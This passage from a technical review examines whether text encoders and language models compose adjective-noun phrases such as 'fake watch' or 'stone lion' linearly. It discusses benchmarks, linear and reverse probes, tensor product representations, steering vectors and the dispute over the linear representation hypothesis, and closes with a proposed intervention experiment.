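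The predicted order does not hold for the original encoder, because relational phrases had the highest score. Some scores also reflect the benchmark more than the encoder. For "toy ticket", the trained encoder chose "play ticket", but the listed paraphrase was "pass lookalike", so the answer was marked wrong. Mohr and colleagues acknowledge this case and a similar one, in which "purported culprit" was marked wrong for "alleged culprit". They class "bogus ticket" for "spurious ticket" as a real failure, although it seems a better paraphrase than the listed one. The privative scores therefore probably understate what the encoder can do. The worst relational failures were on phrases such as "city cup" and "summer account", which few readers could paraphrase with confidence either.

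### Negated definitions

Mohr and colleagues negated definitions by inserting "not", as in "is not a warm-blooded vertebrate". The original encoder scored 0.470 on these, where guessing gives 0.5. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen correct definition is closer to its term than a randomly chosen negated definition is to its own. If both sets of similarities are normally distributed with equal spread, 0.470 means that negated definitions were closer by about a tenth of a standard deviation on average. Inserting "not" therefore had almost no effect on the encoder's similarities, and the slight effect was in the wrong direction.

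If "not" hardly changes such an encoder's embeddings, a linear rule can leave the word out and still predict them well. The embeddings are then easy to predict partly because they don't capture the meaning of "not".

After training, the score rose to 0.980. But the hard negatives came from the same five rules as the test items, including the insertion of "not", and training on synonyms and definitions alone gave a score of only 0.528. So the encoder learned to detect an inserted "not" but showed little sign of learning about negation more generally, since its score on privative phrases, which also involve negation, hardly changed.

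### Whether a fake watch is a watch

Mohr and colleagues also prove that privative phrases create a conflict for any single similarity score. An encoder cannot place both "fake gun" and real guns close to "gun" while keeping "fake gun" away from real guns. If the embeddings of "fake gun" and "rifle" each lie within 20 degrees of "gun", the angle between those two is at most 40 degrees, so their cosine is at least about 0.77.

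This conflict concerns cosine similarity and does not rule out linear composition. An encoder could have a direction for whether something is genuine, and "fake" could move every phrase by the same amount along it. Vector addition would then work perfectly, and a linear classifier could identify the fakes, even if "fake gun" and "rifle" still had a high cosine. A linear rule could therefore easily handle an adjective that always cancels its noun, but it would have difficulty when cancellation depends on the noun.

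Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, used human ratings from an earlier study, which show that whether such an inference holds depends on the noun as well as the adjective. Participants answered questions such as "Is a fake watch a watch?" on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The 798 phrases combine 102 nouns with 12 adjectives, half usually classed as privative and half as subsective. People tend to accept a fake watch as a watch but not a fake dollar bill as a dollar bill. The inference can fail even with a subsective adjective, since a homemade cat is not necessarily a cat.

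Suppose people rated "fake watch" 4 and "fake dollar bill" 1, but rated both "yellow watch" and "yellow dollar bill" 5. Replacing "watch" with "dollar bill" would lower the rating by 3 after "fake" but would not change it after "yellow". No sum of an adjective term and a noun term can produce both results, so an embedding that encoded these judgements in a single direction would contain an interaction between adjective and noun.

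People's answers also depend on context. A fake crowd of paid actors may count as a crowd, while one made of painted dummies probably does not. For 28 phrases, people read one of two short descriptions of a situation before answering, and the description pushed their answers towards yes or no. As with "green leaf", the bare phrase must have the same embedding in both cases.

Ross and colleagues gave the same questions to generative language models, including versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. They first counted an answer as correct if it fell within one standard deviation of the human average. A baseline that answered "definitely yes" for every subsective adjective and "unsure" for every privative one beat all but one of the models. The baseline used no information about the noun, so this test could hardly detect composition.

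A stricter test compared the full distribution of model answers with the human one. Llama 3 70B was the best model overall, with a divergence from the human answers of 0.08 for subsective adjectives and 0.26 for privative ones, where 0 is a perfect match. Giving all five answers equal probability scored 0.20 on the privative adjectives, so the best model did worse than a uniform guess on the phrases where the noun matters most. These models are now old and the experiment did not test embeddings directly, but it shows which phrases are hard.

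The text generators did about as well on phrases that never occur in C4, a large collection of web text, as on common ones, so memorised answers cannot explain their success. Analogy might explain it. For example, a fake watch is a watch, and a handbag, like a watch, is an expensive accessory, so a fake handbag is a handbag. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) concludes that analogy gives similar results in many cases but cannot produce the full set of human inferences.

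That conclusion bears on ridge regression, which also relies on resemblance when applied to a new adjective. The analogies in these studies are more flexible because they draw on whole phrases, so they can use what "fake" does to watches in particular. If they still miss some inferences, a rule in which "fake" contributes the same thing to every phrase is unlikely to capture them.

### How "skilled" changes with its noun

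A skilled surgeon and a skilled carpenter are good at different things, but a French surgeon and a French carpenter are French in the same way. Goodale and Mascarenhas, in *Systematic polysemy in adjective-noun combination in contextual word embeddings*, tested whether the adjective's vector reflects this difference. They put adjectives and professions into ten sentence templates, such as "Robert is a skilled surgeon", and changed only the noun.

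Goodale and Mascarenhas divided subsective adjectives into weakly subsective ones such as "tall", where the noun only sets the standard of comparison, and richly subsective ones such as "skilled" and "good", where the noun determines the activity being judged. In all four models, the vectors of intersective adjectives changed least when the noun changed. Weakly subsective adjectives changed a little more, richly subsective ones much more, and intensional adjectives such as "alleged" and "fake" changed most. These differences between the groups disappeared when they changed the person's name instead of the noun, so the adjectives that changed most were not simply more sensitive to any change in the sentence.

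This is direct evidence of interaction. Under an additive rule, replacing "surgeon" with "carpenter" would shift the vectors of "skilled" and "French" by exactly the same amount. The comparison uses cosines, which also depend on the vectors' lengths, but differences in length are unlikely to explain why the ordering is the same in four models.

They then fitted two probes on Simple English Wikipedia to predict the adjective's final vector, leaving out every profession that appears in the test sentences. One probe used only the adjective's initial vector, before any layer had processed it, and the other used the initial vectors of both the adjective and the noun. The table shows how much adding the noun's vector improved the average cosine between predicted and actual vectors.

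| Model | Intersective | Weakly subsective | Richly subsective | Intensional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence embedding model | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.093 | 0.113 |
| BERT, base | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| BERT, large | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| RoBERTa, large | −0.004 | −0.005 | −0.004 | −0.007 |

The expected pattern is clear in the sentence embedding model, small in BERT and absent in RoBERTa. Goodale and Mascarenhas suggest that training on paraphrases may strengthen the effect. If so, the effect should matter more for embedding models than for the older transformers they compared.

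The probes have a single linear layer, so they cannot represent an interaction between adjective and noun. The two-word probe adds the same noun term whatever the adjective is. That term helps with "skilled" but does little for "French", as one would expect if the noun affects the two adjectives differently. The evidence of interaction is therefore the difference between the columns, since a high score for the probe on its own would be evidence of additivity.

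One test used artificial vectors that resemble noun vectors but belong to no word, to check whether the effect extends to unfamiliar nouns. In the sentence embedding model, the noun then improved the predictions by only 0.016 for richly subsective adjectives and 0.022 for intensional ones, and worsened them for the other two groups. In BERT and RoBERTa, it worsened them for every group. The systematic part of the effect thus seems much smaller than the part that depends on familiar nouns.

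Goodale and Mascarenhas also looked at the nouns. If "fake" widens the meaning of "gun", as Partee proposes, intensional adjectives should change a noun's vector more than other adjectives do. They found no such pattern, and in the sentence embedding model nouns varied most after intersective adjectives. They wonder whether stereotypes are responsible, since a communist accountant may differ from a capitalist accountant in more than politics. A simpler explanation is that the groups contain different adjectives, and "communist" and "diabetic" may be further apart in meaning than "alleged" and "presumed". An additive rule could produce this result, but not the result for adjectives, because there every group of adjectives appeared with the same nouns.

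These measurements are of one token's vector inside a sentence. With mean pooling, an interaction at "skilled" would carry over into the embedding of "skilled surgeon" unless the other tokens cancelled it. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not measure how much of a whole embedding the interaction makes up.

### Phrases made of the same words

Cosines between phrase vectors can agree with human similarity ratings just because similar phrases share words. Yu and Ettinger (2020) controlled for this overlap in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, which studied BERT, RoBERTa and three other transformers from 2018 and 2019. None of the five had the contrastive training used for today's embedding models.

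The models' cosine similarities correlated well with human ratings on 3,345 pairs of phrases. Yu and Ettinger then kept only the 410 pairs whose phrases contain the same two words in opposite orders. People gave "adult female" and "female adult" a similarity of 0.81 out of 1, but "law school" and "school law" only 0.38. On these pairs the correlations fell sharply, often to about zero. Placing the phrases in sentences raised the correlations, but none reached 0.3.

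These pairs are a good way to separate vector addition from a shared linear map. Addition ignores word order, so it predicts a cosine of 1 for every pair. Under a shared linear map, the two predictions differ by

(Au + Bv) − (Av + Bu) = (A − B)(u − v)

The difference is large when the map treats first and second words differently and the two words are far apart. "Adult" and "female" may well be closer than "law" and "school", so a shared linear map could rank these two examples correctly without any interaction. A good correlation on these pairs would therefore not rule out a linear rule, though a correlation near zero does show that the models failed to match people.

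Yu and Ettinger found the same drop when they trained a small non-linear classifier to recognise paraphrases, so the failure does not come from relying on cosine similarity. They chose pairs in which exactly half the words match. For example, "communication infrastructure" means the same as "telecommunications infrastructure" but not the same as "data infrastructure". Accuracy was very high on ordinary pairs but fell on these to just above the 50 per cent expected by chance, or at best to about 60 per cent when the phrases appeared in sentences.

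The models did well on a classic test of word senses, in which "horse ran" should be closer to "gallop" than to "dissolve", and "color ran" should be closer to "dissolve". Yu and Ettinger suspect that word content explains this too. "Horse" is already close to "gallop", so a model could pass by adding the vectors of "horse" and "ran".

### The relation between two nouns

A mountain cabin is a cabin in the mountains, while a mountain magazine is a magazine about them. Ormerod and colleagues tested whether transformers represent this difference, using groups of compounds in which shared words and shared relations vary independently. For example, "mountain breeze" has the same relation as "kitchen breeze" but a different one from "storm breeze", a breeze during a storm.

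In the English models, compounds that share a relation tended to have more similar vectors. The correlations were modest, peaking at around 0.2 in RoBERTa. For BERT and RoBERTa, the correlations were mostly higher when the model processed the two nouns together ("They are war riots") than when it processed them in separate sentences ("It is a war", "They are riots") and the researchers averaged the results.

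A second experiment used 60 compounds for which 34 people had judged the suitability of 18 possible relations. Ormerod and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the compound's vector to its 18 suitability scores, using 58 compounds at a time. They then checked whether the predictions for the other two compounds matched the human scores better when paired correctly than when swapped. In all four English-only models, processing the nouns together gave better results than processing them separately at every layer, though the gain was not significant at BERT's first layer.

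The separate condition in effect tests addition, because a linear function of an average is a sum of one term for each word. The gain from joint reading is therefore relation information that this sum lacks. A shared linear map with a separate matrix for each noun position might still recover some of that information. It could learn that "mountain" in first position often indicates a place, whereas the average treats both nouns alike.

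The regression's mistakes show how strongly individual words influence it. It predicted that construction equipment is made of construction, probably because "steel equipment" was among its examples. It also predicted that breakfast sugar is derived from breakfast.

Ormerod and colleagues note that their findings partly conflict with those of Yu and Ettinger, who found little evidence of composition in some of the same models. The two studies test the vectors for different things. A regression can extract information about a relation from a vector even when that information affects cosines too little for them to match similarity ratings.

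### Entailment in text generators

Dhar and colleagues compared what text generators answer with what linear classifiers can read from their internal vectors. They used three tests:

- **AddOne** asks whether a sentence still holds after removing an adjective. "The runner set a new record" entails "The runner set a record", but the arrest of an alleged thief does not entail the arrest of a thief.
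- **PLANE** asks whether an adjective carries over to a broader noun. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- **CompComb** has 45 sets of three words, such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat", and asks which of the longer words is closer in meaning to the short one.

The models came from the Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2 families and, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Their scores varied widely. On AddOne, the base version of Llama 2 7B scored 78 out of 100, and the version trained to follow instructions scored 18. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 78 with 7 billion parameters and 13 with 14 billion. Dhar and colleagues conclude that larger size and instruction training do not reliably improve composition.

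The scores suggest that some models were not composing anything. Five of the twelve scored exactly 33.33 on PLANE, which is the score on this measure for always giving the same answer to a balanced set of yes-or-no questions. Three different models scored exactly 78.49 on AddOne, which a constant answer would score if it were correct for about 85 per cent of the questions. Much of the variation on AddOne may therefore depend more on how often a model gives each answer than on how well it handles adjective meaning.

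The linear classifiers gave steadier results. They beat a random baseline across models and layers, usually by the widest margin in the middle layers, and their scores changed little with model size or instruction training. But if the baseline guesses at random, it would score only about 57 on AddOne, and a classifier could comfortably beat that by always choosing the most common answer.

PLANE has a different weakness, because its correct answers depend on the adjective's class and the form of the question. A classifier that recognises "small" as subsective can answer questions about small elephants without any information about elephants. Ross and colleagues object that this may make the task ill-defined, because an adjective such as "fake" supports different inferences with different nouns.

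For CompComb, Dhar and colleagues compared cosines instead of training a classifier. A sum could also pass this test, because "trench" is probably closer to "coat" than "turn" is.

None of these results shows that the vectors are sums. A linear classifier needs a direction that separates entailments from other cases, and such a direction can exist whether or not the adjective and noun interact. Dhar and colleagues also state that their analysis does not establish a causal relationship between the information in the vectors and the models' answers.

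### Phrases that would test a linear rule harder

Most of the adjectives in Nagar and colleagues' grid are colours and materials, which makes most of its phrases an easy case for a linear rule. "Red" adds much the same information to "ball" as to "phone", and it leaves the meaning of both nouns intact. Much of the variance among the phrases comes from the large differences between nouns and between colours and materials, and a sum of an adjective term and a noun term can reproduce all of these differences. An encoder that represented only which two words it had received would therefore score very well on this grid.

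Material adjectives are more likely than colour adjectives to stop the noun from applying. A metal phone is a phone, but a metal papaya is not a papaya, so the grid already contains some phrases in which an interaction should appear. One could measure the interaction separately for colours and materials using the same embeddings.

The studies in this section suggest harder material:

| Phrases | What changes with the noun or the order | What an additive rule does |
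|---|---|---|
| fake watch, fake dollar bill | whether the thing still counts as what the noun names | gives "fake" the same effect on both |
| skilled surgeon, skilled carpenter | which skill the adjective refers to | gives "skilled" the same effect on both |
| mountain cabin, mountain magazine | how the two words are related | gives "mountain" the same effect on both |
| law school, school law | which word names the kind of thing | can tell them apart only if it treats the two positions differently |

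With the ratings used by Ross and colleagues, one could test directly whether linearly predictable embeddings also capture phrase meanings correctly. One would embed all 1,224 combinations of their 12 adjectives and 102 nouns, subtract the best additive fit, and check whether the remainder predicts which phrases people rate unusually high or low given their adjective and noun. If a linear rule predicts the embeddings well but the remainder still predicts the ratings, the encoder distinguishes fake watches from fake dollar bills in a way that the rule misses. If the remainder is close to zero, the rule fits well because the encoder does not represent that distinction.

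## From a good linear fit to claims about a model's internals

Even if a shared linear map predicts the embeddings of new phrases almost perfectly, this does not establish that, inside the network, the model composes "red ball" by adding a contribution from "red" to a contribution from "ball". The map's inputs, the embeddings of "red" and "ball", come from separate runs, and the model computes neither of them while it processes "red ball". If the model does add word contributions, it must do so with internal vectors that the regression does not use.

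### Outputs that leave the steps open

Different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. The ReLU, a common non-linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Two ReLUs can compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x for every input, so a network of non-linear units can have an exactly linear output. A lookup table of 625 stored phrase vectors could also be perfectly additive, without composing anything, if its entries happened to form parallelograms.

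Commercial models offer few ways to tell such cases apart. Google, Mistral and OpenAI return one vector per text, so Nagar and colleagues could change the input and compare outputs, but could not read or alter any layer. Their results on invented compounds such as "zoodough" rule out a stored table, but are compatible with any mechanism that generalises to new compounds. With an open model such as EmbeddingGemma, anyone can inspect and change the vectors in every layer.

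### Why random features pass a linear probe

Most linear probes predict a property of the input from the network's vector. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a high score on such a probe is weak evidence about how the vector is organised. They studied vision models, where the properties, or factors, are things like an object's position in a picture.

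The argument starts from a network with random weights. Each number in its output is an arbitrary curved function of the factors. With enough of these functions, a weighted sum of them can approximate almost any smooth function of the factors, including the factors themselves, much as a sum of waves can approximate a straight line over an interval. A linear probe computes such a weighted sum, so it will succeed on a wide enough random network even though the network has learned nothing.

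Kutluozen and colleagues add a reverse test, which predicts the network's vector from the factors and measures the share of the vector's variance they explain. Suppose a vector has 100 unrelated numbers with equal variance, and one of them is the factor itself. A forward probe, which predicts the factor from the vector, scores a perfect 1. The factor explains only a hundredth of the vector's variance, so the reverse score is 0.01.

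They checked both tests in a simulation. They drew two factors at random between −1 and 1, converted them into 256 cosine waves with fixed random settings, and fed the waves to a small ReLU network with 1,024 outputs. They left some networks untrained and trained others so that a linear readout could recover the factors.

| Network | Forward score | Reverse score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |
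| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.784 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.994 |

Weight decay penalises the large weights needed to read a factor from a low-variance direction, so it pushes the factors into the directions where the outputs vary most. The forward score cannot show this difference between the two trained networks.

The simulation also gives an example of a trained non-linear network with nearly linear outputs. A ReLU network applies a different linear function in each region of its input space. The 2,000 test inputs fell into 1,988 regions on average, so nearly every input had its own linear function. Yet with weight decay, the outputs were almost exactly a linear function of the two factors. Someone who saw only the factors and the outputs would have no reason to suspect the cosines or the regions.

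Real vision models fell well short of this. In DINOv3, an image model, a linear probe recovered 12 object positions in artificial scenes with an average score of 0.88. A copy with random weights reached 0.66 with a tuned ridge penalty. The reverse scores were only 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the random copy. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model tested, the forward score rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while the reverse score fell from 0.26 to 0.17, so positions were easiest to recover from the largest model's vectors even though they accounted for the smallest share of the variance there.

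### Composition probes already run in reverse

Predicting a phrase's embedding from its words is a reverse test, and the variance explained in phrase embeddings is the same quantity as Kutluozen and colleagues' reverse score with the word embeddings as the factors. To score well, a composition probe therefore has to reproduce the directions in which phrase embeddings differ most. Finding traces of the two words in a minor part of the phrase embedding is not enough. The entailment classifiers of Dhar and colleagues are forward tests, which predict from the embeddings, so they could succeed using only such traces.

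Whether a result avoids this criticism also depends on how the fit is scored. Nagar and colleagues ran their regression in the right direction to avoid it, but they reported raw cosines, which anisotropy inflates, so the criticism still affects their results.

An untrained control is still needed when the measure is variance explained. On two standard image benchmarks, dSprites and MPI3D, trained models decoded the factors better than random networks but had lower reverse scores. The random networks concentrated most of their variance in a few directions, which made their representations easy to predict. An untrained text encoder could do the same with phrases.

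The highest possible reverse score depends on how many directions the factors vary in. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore divide the score by a ceiling, the share of variance in the r largest principal directions of the embeddings, where r is the number of independent factors. On a grid of 25 adjectives and 25 nouns, r is 48. If the 48 largest directions held 92 per cent of the variance, no linear prediction from the words could score above 0.92 on that grid, and at least 8 per cent of the variance would have to be interaction between adjective and noun. A score of 0.90 would then be 98 per cent of the ceiling.

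Kutluozen and colleagues treat a high reverse score as necessary but not sufficient for the kind of linear representation they define. They also warn that the test gives little weight to factors in low-variance directions. For phrases, such factors could include whether a stone lion is alive.

### Structure that a linear test misses

A low score from a forward linear probe is also hard to interpret, because the probe can fail even when the representation is perfectly linear. Suppose a single number h encodes two yes-or-no facts, x and y, as h = x + 2y. Because h is an exact weighted sum of x and y, a reverse test would score 1. But x is 1 when h is 1 or 3, and 0 when h is 0 or 2, so no cut-off on h can recover x.

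A poor fit can also come from probing for the wrong property. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a transformer trained on Othello move sequences. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99 per cent in the fourth layer. The two properties carry the same information once one knows whose turn it is. If the owner is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the player to move is +1 for black and −1 for white, the piece's colour is the product of the two. No sum of an owner term and a turn term can produce that product, so a vector that stores owner and turn linearly may not store colour linearly.

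Composition can also be regular without being additive. For example, a model might place nouns evenly around a circle, with each adjective rotating the noun by its own angle. If the adjectives' angles are also spread evenly around the circle, the phrase embeddings average to zero for every adjective and every noun, so the best additive fit explains none of the variance. Adding the noun's and adjective's angles would still predict every phrase. If ridge regression fails on a set of phrases, one should try other composition functions before concluding that the model has memorised the phrases or represents them haphazardly.

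### Encoded and used

A network's vectors can contain information that its later steps don't use, such as leftovers from earlier processing. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend probes mainly for finding hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervention.

One such test, amnesic probing, removes the information a probe has found. If w is the probe's direction and h is an internal vector, the edited vector is

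h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

After this edit, h̃ has no component along w, so that probe gives the same output for every input. If the model then does worse at some task, the removed component mattered for that task. If the model does equally well, the component may have been irrelevant, or the same information may be present elsewhere in the network. The edit can also damage other information that lies in the same direction.

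A restricted form of activation patching copies information instead of removing it. The researcher takes the component of h in the probe's directions from a run on one text and inserts it into a run on another. If the output shifts accordingly, the component can influence the model in the way the probe suggests. The probe should be simple here too, because sufficiently complex maps could match even a randomly initialised network to a chosen causal explanation, according to a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that Barez and colleagues cite.

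A finished embedding is "used" in a more limited sense, because no layer comes after it. Search software typically compares it with other embeddings by cosine, so each direction matters in proportion to what it adds to the dot product. A direction with 1 per cent of the variance will change few search results, even if a classifier can decode it perfectly. Variance explained is therefore a reasonable guide to what matters in the final embedding. It is a poor guide inside the network, where a small component can matter a great deal because later layers may amplify it.

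### Role-bound vectors

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive intervention evidence for linear structure. It starts from the problem that plain addition ignores word order, while a representation of "cats chase dogs" has to record which word is the subject and which is the object.

Their solution is the tensor product representation, which Smolensky introduced in 1987. It describes a text as a set of fillers (the words) and roles (their positions). Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r is the table of all products of an entry of f and an entry of r, and this table is the role-bound vector for that word in that position. The representation of the whole text adds up these tables and converts the total into a vector of the right size:

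e = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

The sum runs over the words, W is a matrix that reads the table as one long list, and b is a constant vector.

For an adjective-noun phrase this is almost the same thing as a shared linear map. There are two roles, modifier and head, so

e = W(f_red ⊗ r_mod) + W(f_ball ⊗ r_head) + b

Once the role is fixed, every entry of f ⊗ r is a constant times an entry of f. The first term is therefore a matrix times f_red, and the second is another matrix times f_ball. Call the matrices A and B:

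e = A f_red + B f_ball + b

Any A and B can arise this way, because when r_mod = (1, 0) and r_head = (0, 1), W can be the two matrices placed side by side. The resulting map differs from the one that ridge regression fits only in its word vectors f, which are learned from the phrases instead of being the embeddings of the separate words.

In a role-bound sum, the tensor product combines each word with its role and never with another word, so the adjective and noun do not interact. The phrase vectors therefore form parallelograms, as they do under any shared linear map. Zhang and McCoy derive additive analogies from this. They model template sentences as role-bound sums, and differences calculated from the model completed analogies at least as well as differences between real embeddings did.

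In an ordinary grid of phrases, each word has only one role, so the grid cannot distinguish a model that binds words to roles from one that has a separate vector for each word in each position. Telling them apart requires words such as "glass" or "stone" that occur in both roles. One can then fit the regression without any phrase in which "glass" comes first and check whether it predicts the embedding of "glass ball" from what it learned about "glass" as a noun.

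### Replacing a model's own representations

McCoy and colleagues fitted role-bound sums to a network's internal vectors, replaced the vectors with these sums, and checked whether the network still gave the right output. This test is stricter than measuring variance explained because it depends on how the rest of the network uses the vectors.

They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. With roles that gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, the networks were on average at least 97 per cent accurate for every combination of task and design. Sums that gave all letters the same role failed, except when the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, where the original order does not matter. A scheme with 729 roles, based on each letter's neighbours, did worse than the scheme with 21 positional roles, so the success does not come merely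 from having many parameters.

They then tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open text generator from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three ways of rewriting a sentence. They replaced the vectors for the variable part of the input in all 25 layers and left those for the fixed instructions unchanged. With roles suited to each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's.

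Next, McCoy and colleagues edited individual parts. To change "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. The model should then write about polite economists when asked to put the sentence into the present tense. Edits that moved an adjective this way succeeded 98 per cent of the time, and the average across 31 kinds of edit was 90 per cent. When they edited only the vectors at the word's own position, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often, so information about structure seems to be spread over the other tokens.

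They also tested words in roles that they had left out of fitting. If a sum had no systematic way to combine words with roles, matching n leftover words to n empty slots would be guesswork, with a 1 in n! chance of being right, or one in six for three words. The role-bound sums clearly beat this baseline on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic.

Zhang and McCoy reproduced the effects of activation patching in the same way. Patching copies an internal vector from a run on "the linguist will see the student" into a run on "the actor will see the student". They instead calculated the change from the role-bound difference between "linguist" and "actor". Over all layers and positions, the effects of the calculated and copied vectors correlated at 0.9998 or higher in three text generators.

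These experiments are strong evidence that text generators use vectors close to sums of word contributions. But the tasks mostly require the model to track which item is where. To write "the polite economists stop the tourists", a model has to put "polite" before "economists", but it doesn't have to represent how polite economists differ from polite tourists. A replacement vector that discarded all interaction between adjective and noun could therefore still pass these tests.

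McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector at its full stop. The network reproduced 71 per cent of complex sentences exactly from vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96 per cent from role-bound approximations of those vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors have the role-bound structure in an imperfect form. Whatever the approximations leave out is noise for reconstructing the words, but it might still matter for the meaning of the combination. They also suggest that such deviations could give networks abilities that purely symbolic systems lack.

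They do not claim to know how the networks build these vectors, or that any network calculates a tensor product. Several other ways of binding words to roles are special cases of their formula, so a good fit does not show which one a network uses.

### One steering vector with four effects

Researchers can influence a model's output by adding a vector, called a steering vector, to its internal vectors while it runs. This often works, and many researchers take it as evidence that models represent concepts as directions. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) tested two assumptions behind this view that Chris Olah of Anthropic had described in 2024. "Composition as addition" means that a model represents two features together by adding their vectors. "Intensity as scaling" means that a longer vector represents more of the same feature.

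Hewitt, who with Liang introduced control tasks for probes, found that the effects of steering vectors in common language models don't always scale or add linearly. In one experiment, adding the same vector at four different strengths steered for four different tasks, one at each strength. In another, two vectors each steered for a different task, but their sum steered for a third, unrelated task.

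Non-linear layers make this possible. Suppose a later unit receives a steering vector at strength α and computes

max(0, α − 1) − 2 max(0, α − 2) + max(0, α − 3)

The result is zero up to α = 1, rises to 1 at α = 2, then returns to zero at α = 3 and stays there, so the unit responds only to medium strengths. Four such units with different thresholds would respond to four different strengths of the same vector. This is only an illustration, since Hewitt's experiments concern the models' behavior, not which units are responsible for it.

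One objection is that Hewitt found the vectors by optimising them for these effects, so they may not resemble anything the models normally produce. Hewitt replies that the usual alternatives, such as the difference between two average activations, are no more natural, and that optimised vectors steer better. Hewitt challenges critics to define "natural" precisely, but accepts that a good definition may exist.

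Because of this result, one cannot assume that the rest of the network will treat the sum of two vectors as a combination of their separate effects, even if those effects are known and the sum is close to the vector the model really uses. The result is an existence proof, so it does not show that the vectors for "stone" and "lion" inside a model behave this strangely. It also does not affect finished embeddings, which no further layers process.

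### The dispute over linear representations

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in their vector spaces. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, which covers all the features a network uses, from a weak version, which covers some of them. They counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, many of which assumed the hypothesis to justify a linear method.

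The best case for the hypothesis is that it makes successful predictions that would be expected to fail if directions were irrelevant to how models work. A sum fitted to one set of sentences predicts how an edit will affect other sentences, including ones that use words in new roles. The geometry of concept vectors can also predict failures. In *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), Lu, Zhang and colleagues trained small networks on SCAN, a benchmark of simple commands that tests new combinations of familiar parts. The networks failed on combinations whose concept vectors interfered with one another. According to a 2026 summary by Harvard's Kempner Institute, the same method identifies scenarios that a large language model is likely to get wrong, without running the model on examples of them. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works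 better when the differences between contrasting examples point in similar directions.

Supporters can also accept Hewitt's experiments, because a network may respond linearly to the vectors it normally produces and erratically to others. McCoy and colleagues edit vectors toward those of another ordinary sentence, so their edits test how the network responds within its normal range.

The best argument against the linear representation hypothesis is that its strong version, which says all features are linear, is false, and its weak version, which allows exceptions, is almost impossible to refute. Some recurrent networks encode a token's position in the length of a vector, and language models place days and months on circles. Karkada and colleagues have derived such circles from the statistics of text. Each new example of a linear feature supports the weak version only for that feature in that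 model, but any failure to find one can be counted as an exception. Lee and colleagues cite work in which relations that are common in text, such as country and capital, had linear representations, but the researchers found none for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

Successful steering may also have little to do with concepts. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, compared steering vectors for 950 concepts with features from the same model found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks vectors down into a small number of recurring directions. The matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4 per cent of cases. The mismatch may come from the autoencoder, since its features are themselves only estimates. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, starts from a different problem. The same vector can work on one input and fail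 on the next, which a single global direction for each concept does not explain.

Both cases are largely sound, because they concern different claims. Hewitt objects to treating linearity as dependable, but does not deny that models contain a surprising amount of linear structure. McCoy and colleagues describe that structure as approximate, not exact. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. For adjective-noun phrases, the dispute therefore has to be settled separately for each model and layer, by changing the vectors.

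### An experiment on adjective-noun phrases

McCoy and colleagues' edits come closest to the experiment that is needed, but they used a text generator and tasks about word position. The equivalent for an embedding model would use phrases in which the adjective's effect depends on the noun:

1. Run an open model such as EmbeddingGemma on a complete grid of adjectives and nouns, all of them single tokens, and save every token's vector after every layer.
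2. At one layer, calculate how the vectors change from "old" to "stone", averaged over all nouns except "lion".
3. Run the model on "old lion", add this average change at the same layer, and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Compare the resulting embedding e′ with the real embedding of "stone lion".

A suitable score is

s = 1 − ‖e′ − e(stone lion)‖² / ‖e(old lion) − e(stone lion)‖²

A score of 1 means the edit turned one phrase's embedding exactly into the other's, and 0 means it brought the embedding no closer.

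Edits between the first and last layers provide the new information, because the results at either end are predictable. Before the first layer, the edit replaces the token "old" with "stone", so the score is always 1. After the last layer, only averaging and matrix multiplication remain, so the score measures how additive the final embeddings are, which a regression could also measure.

| Middle layers | After the last layer | Likely explanation |
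|---|---|---|
| high | high | "stone" makes the same contribution to every noun, and the model carries it through to the output |
| high | low | later layers take separate contributions and work out what is special about a stone lion |
| low | high | the outputs are additive, but the model does not get there by adding these contributions |
| low | low | the words interact early and the effect lasts |

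A regression can fit the last layer well whether the middle layers score high or low, so only high scores at every layer would be evidence that the model composes the phrase linearly. The scores should also be high for many phrases, because in cases like "red ball" and "green ball", the average change an adjective makes may predict the result simply because little depends on the noun.

Instead of averaging over phrases, one could use ridge regression to predict an adjective's contribution at a middle layer from the embedding of the adjective on its own, leaving "crimson" out of the fit. Adding the predicted difference between "crimson" and "red" at that layer during a run on "red ball" should then produce the embedding of "crimson ball". If it did, the regression would have captured something that affects the later layers, not just a pattern in the outputs.

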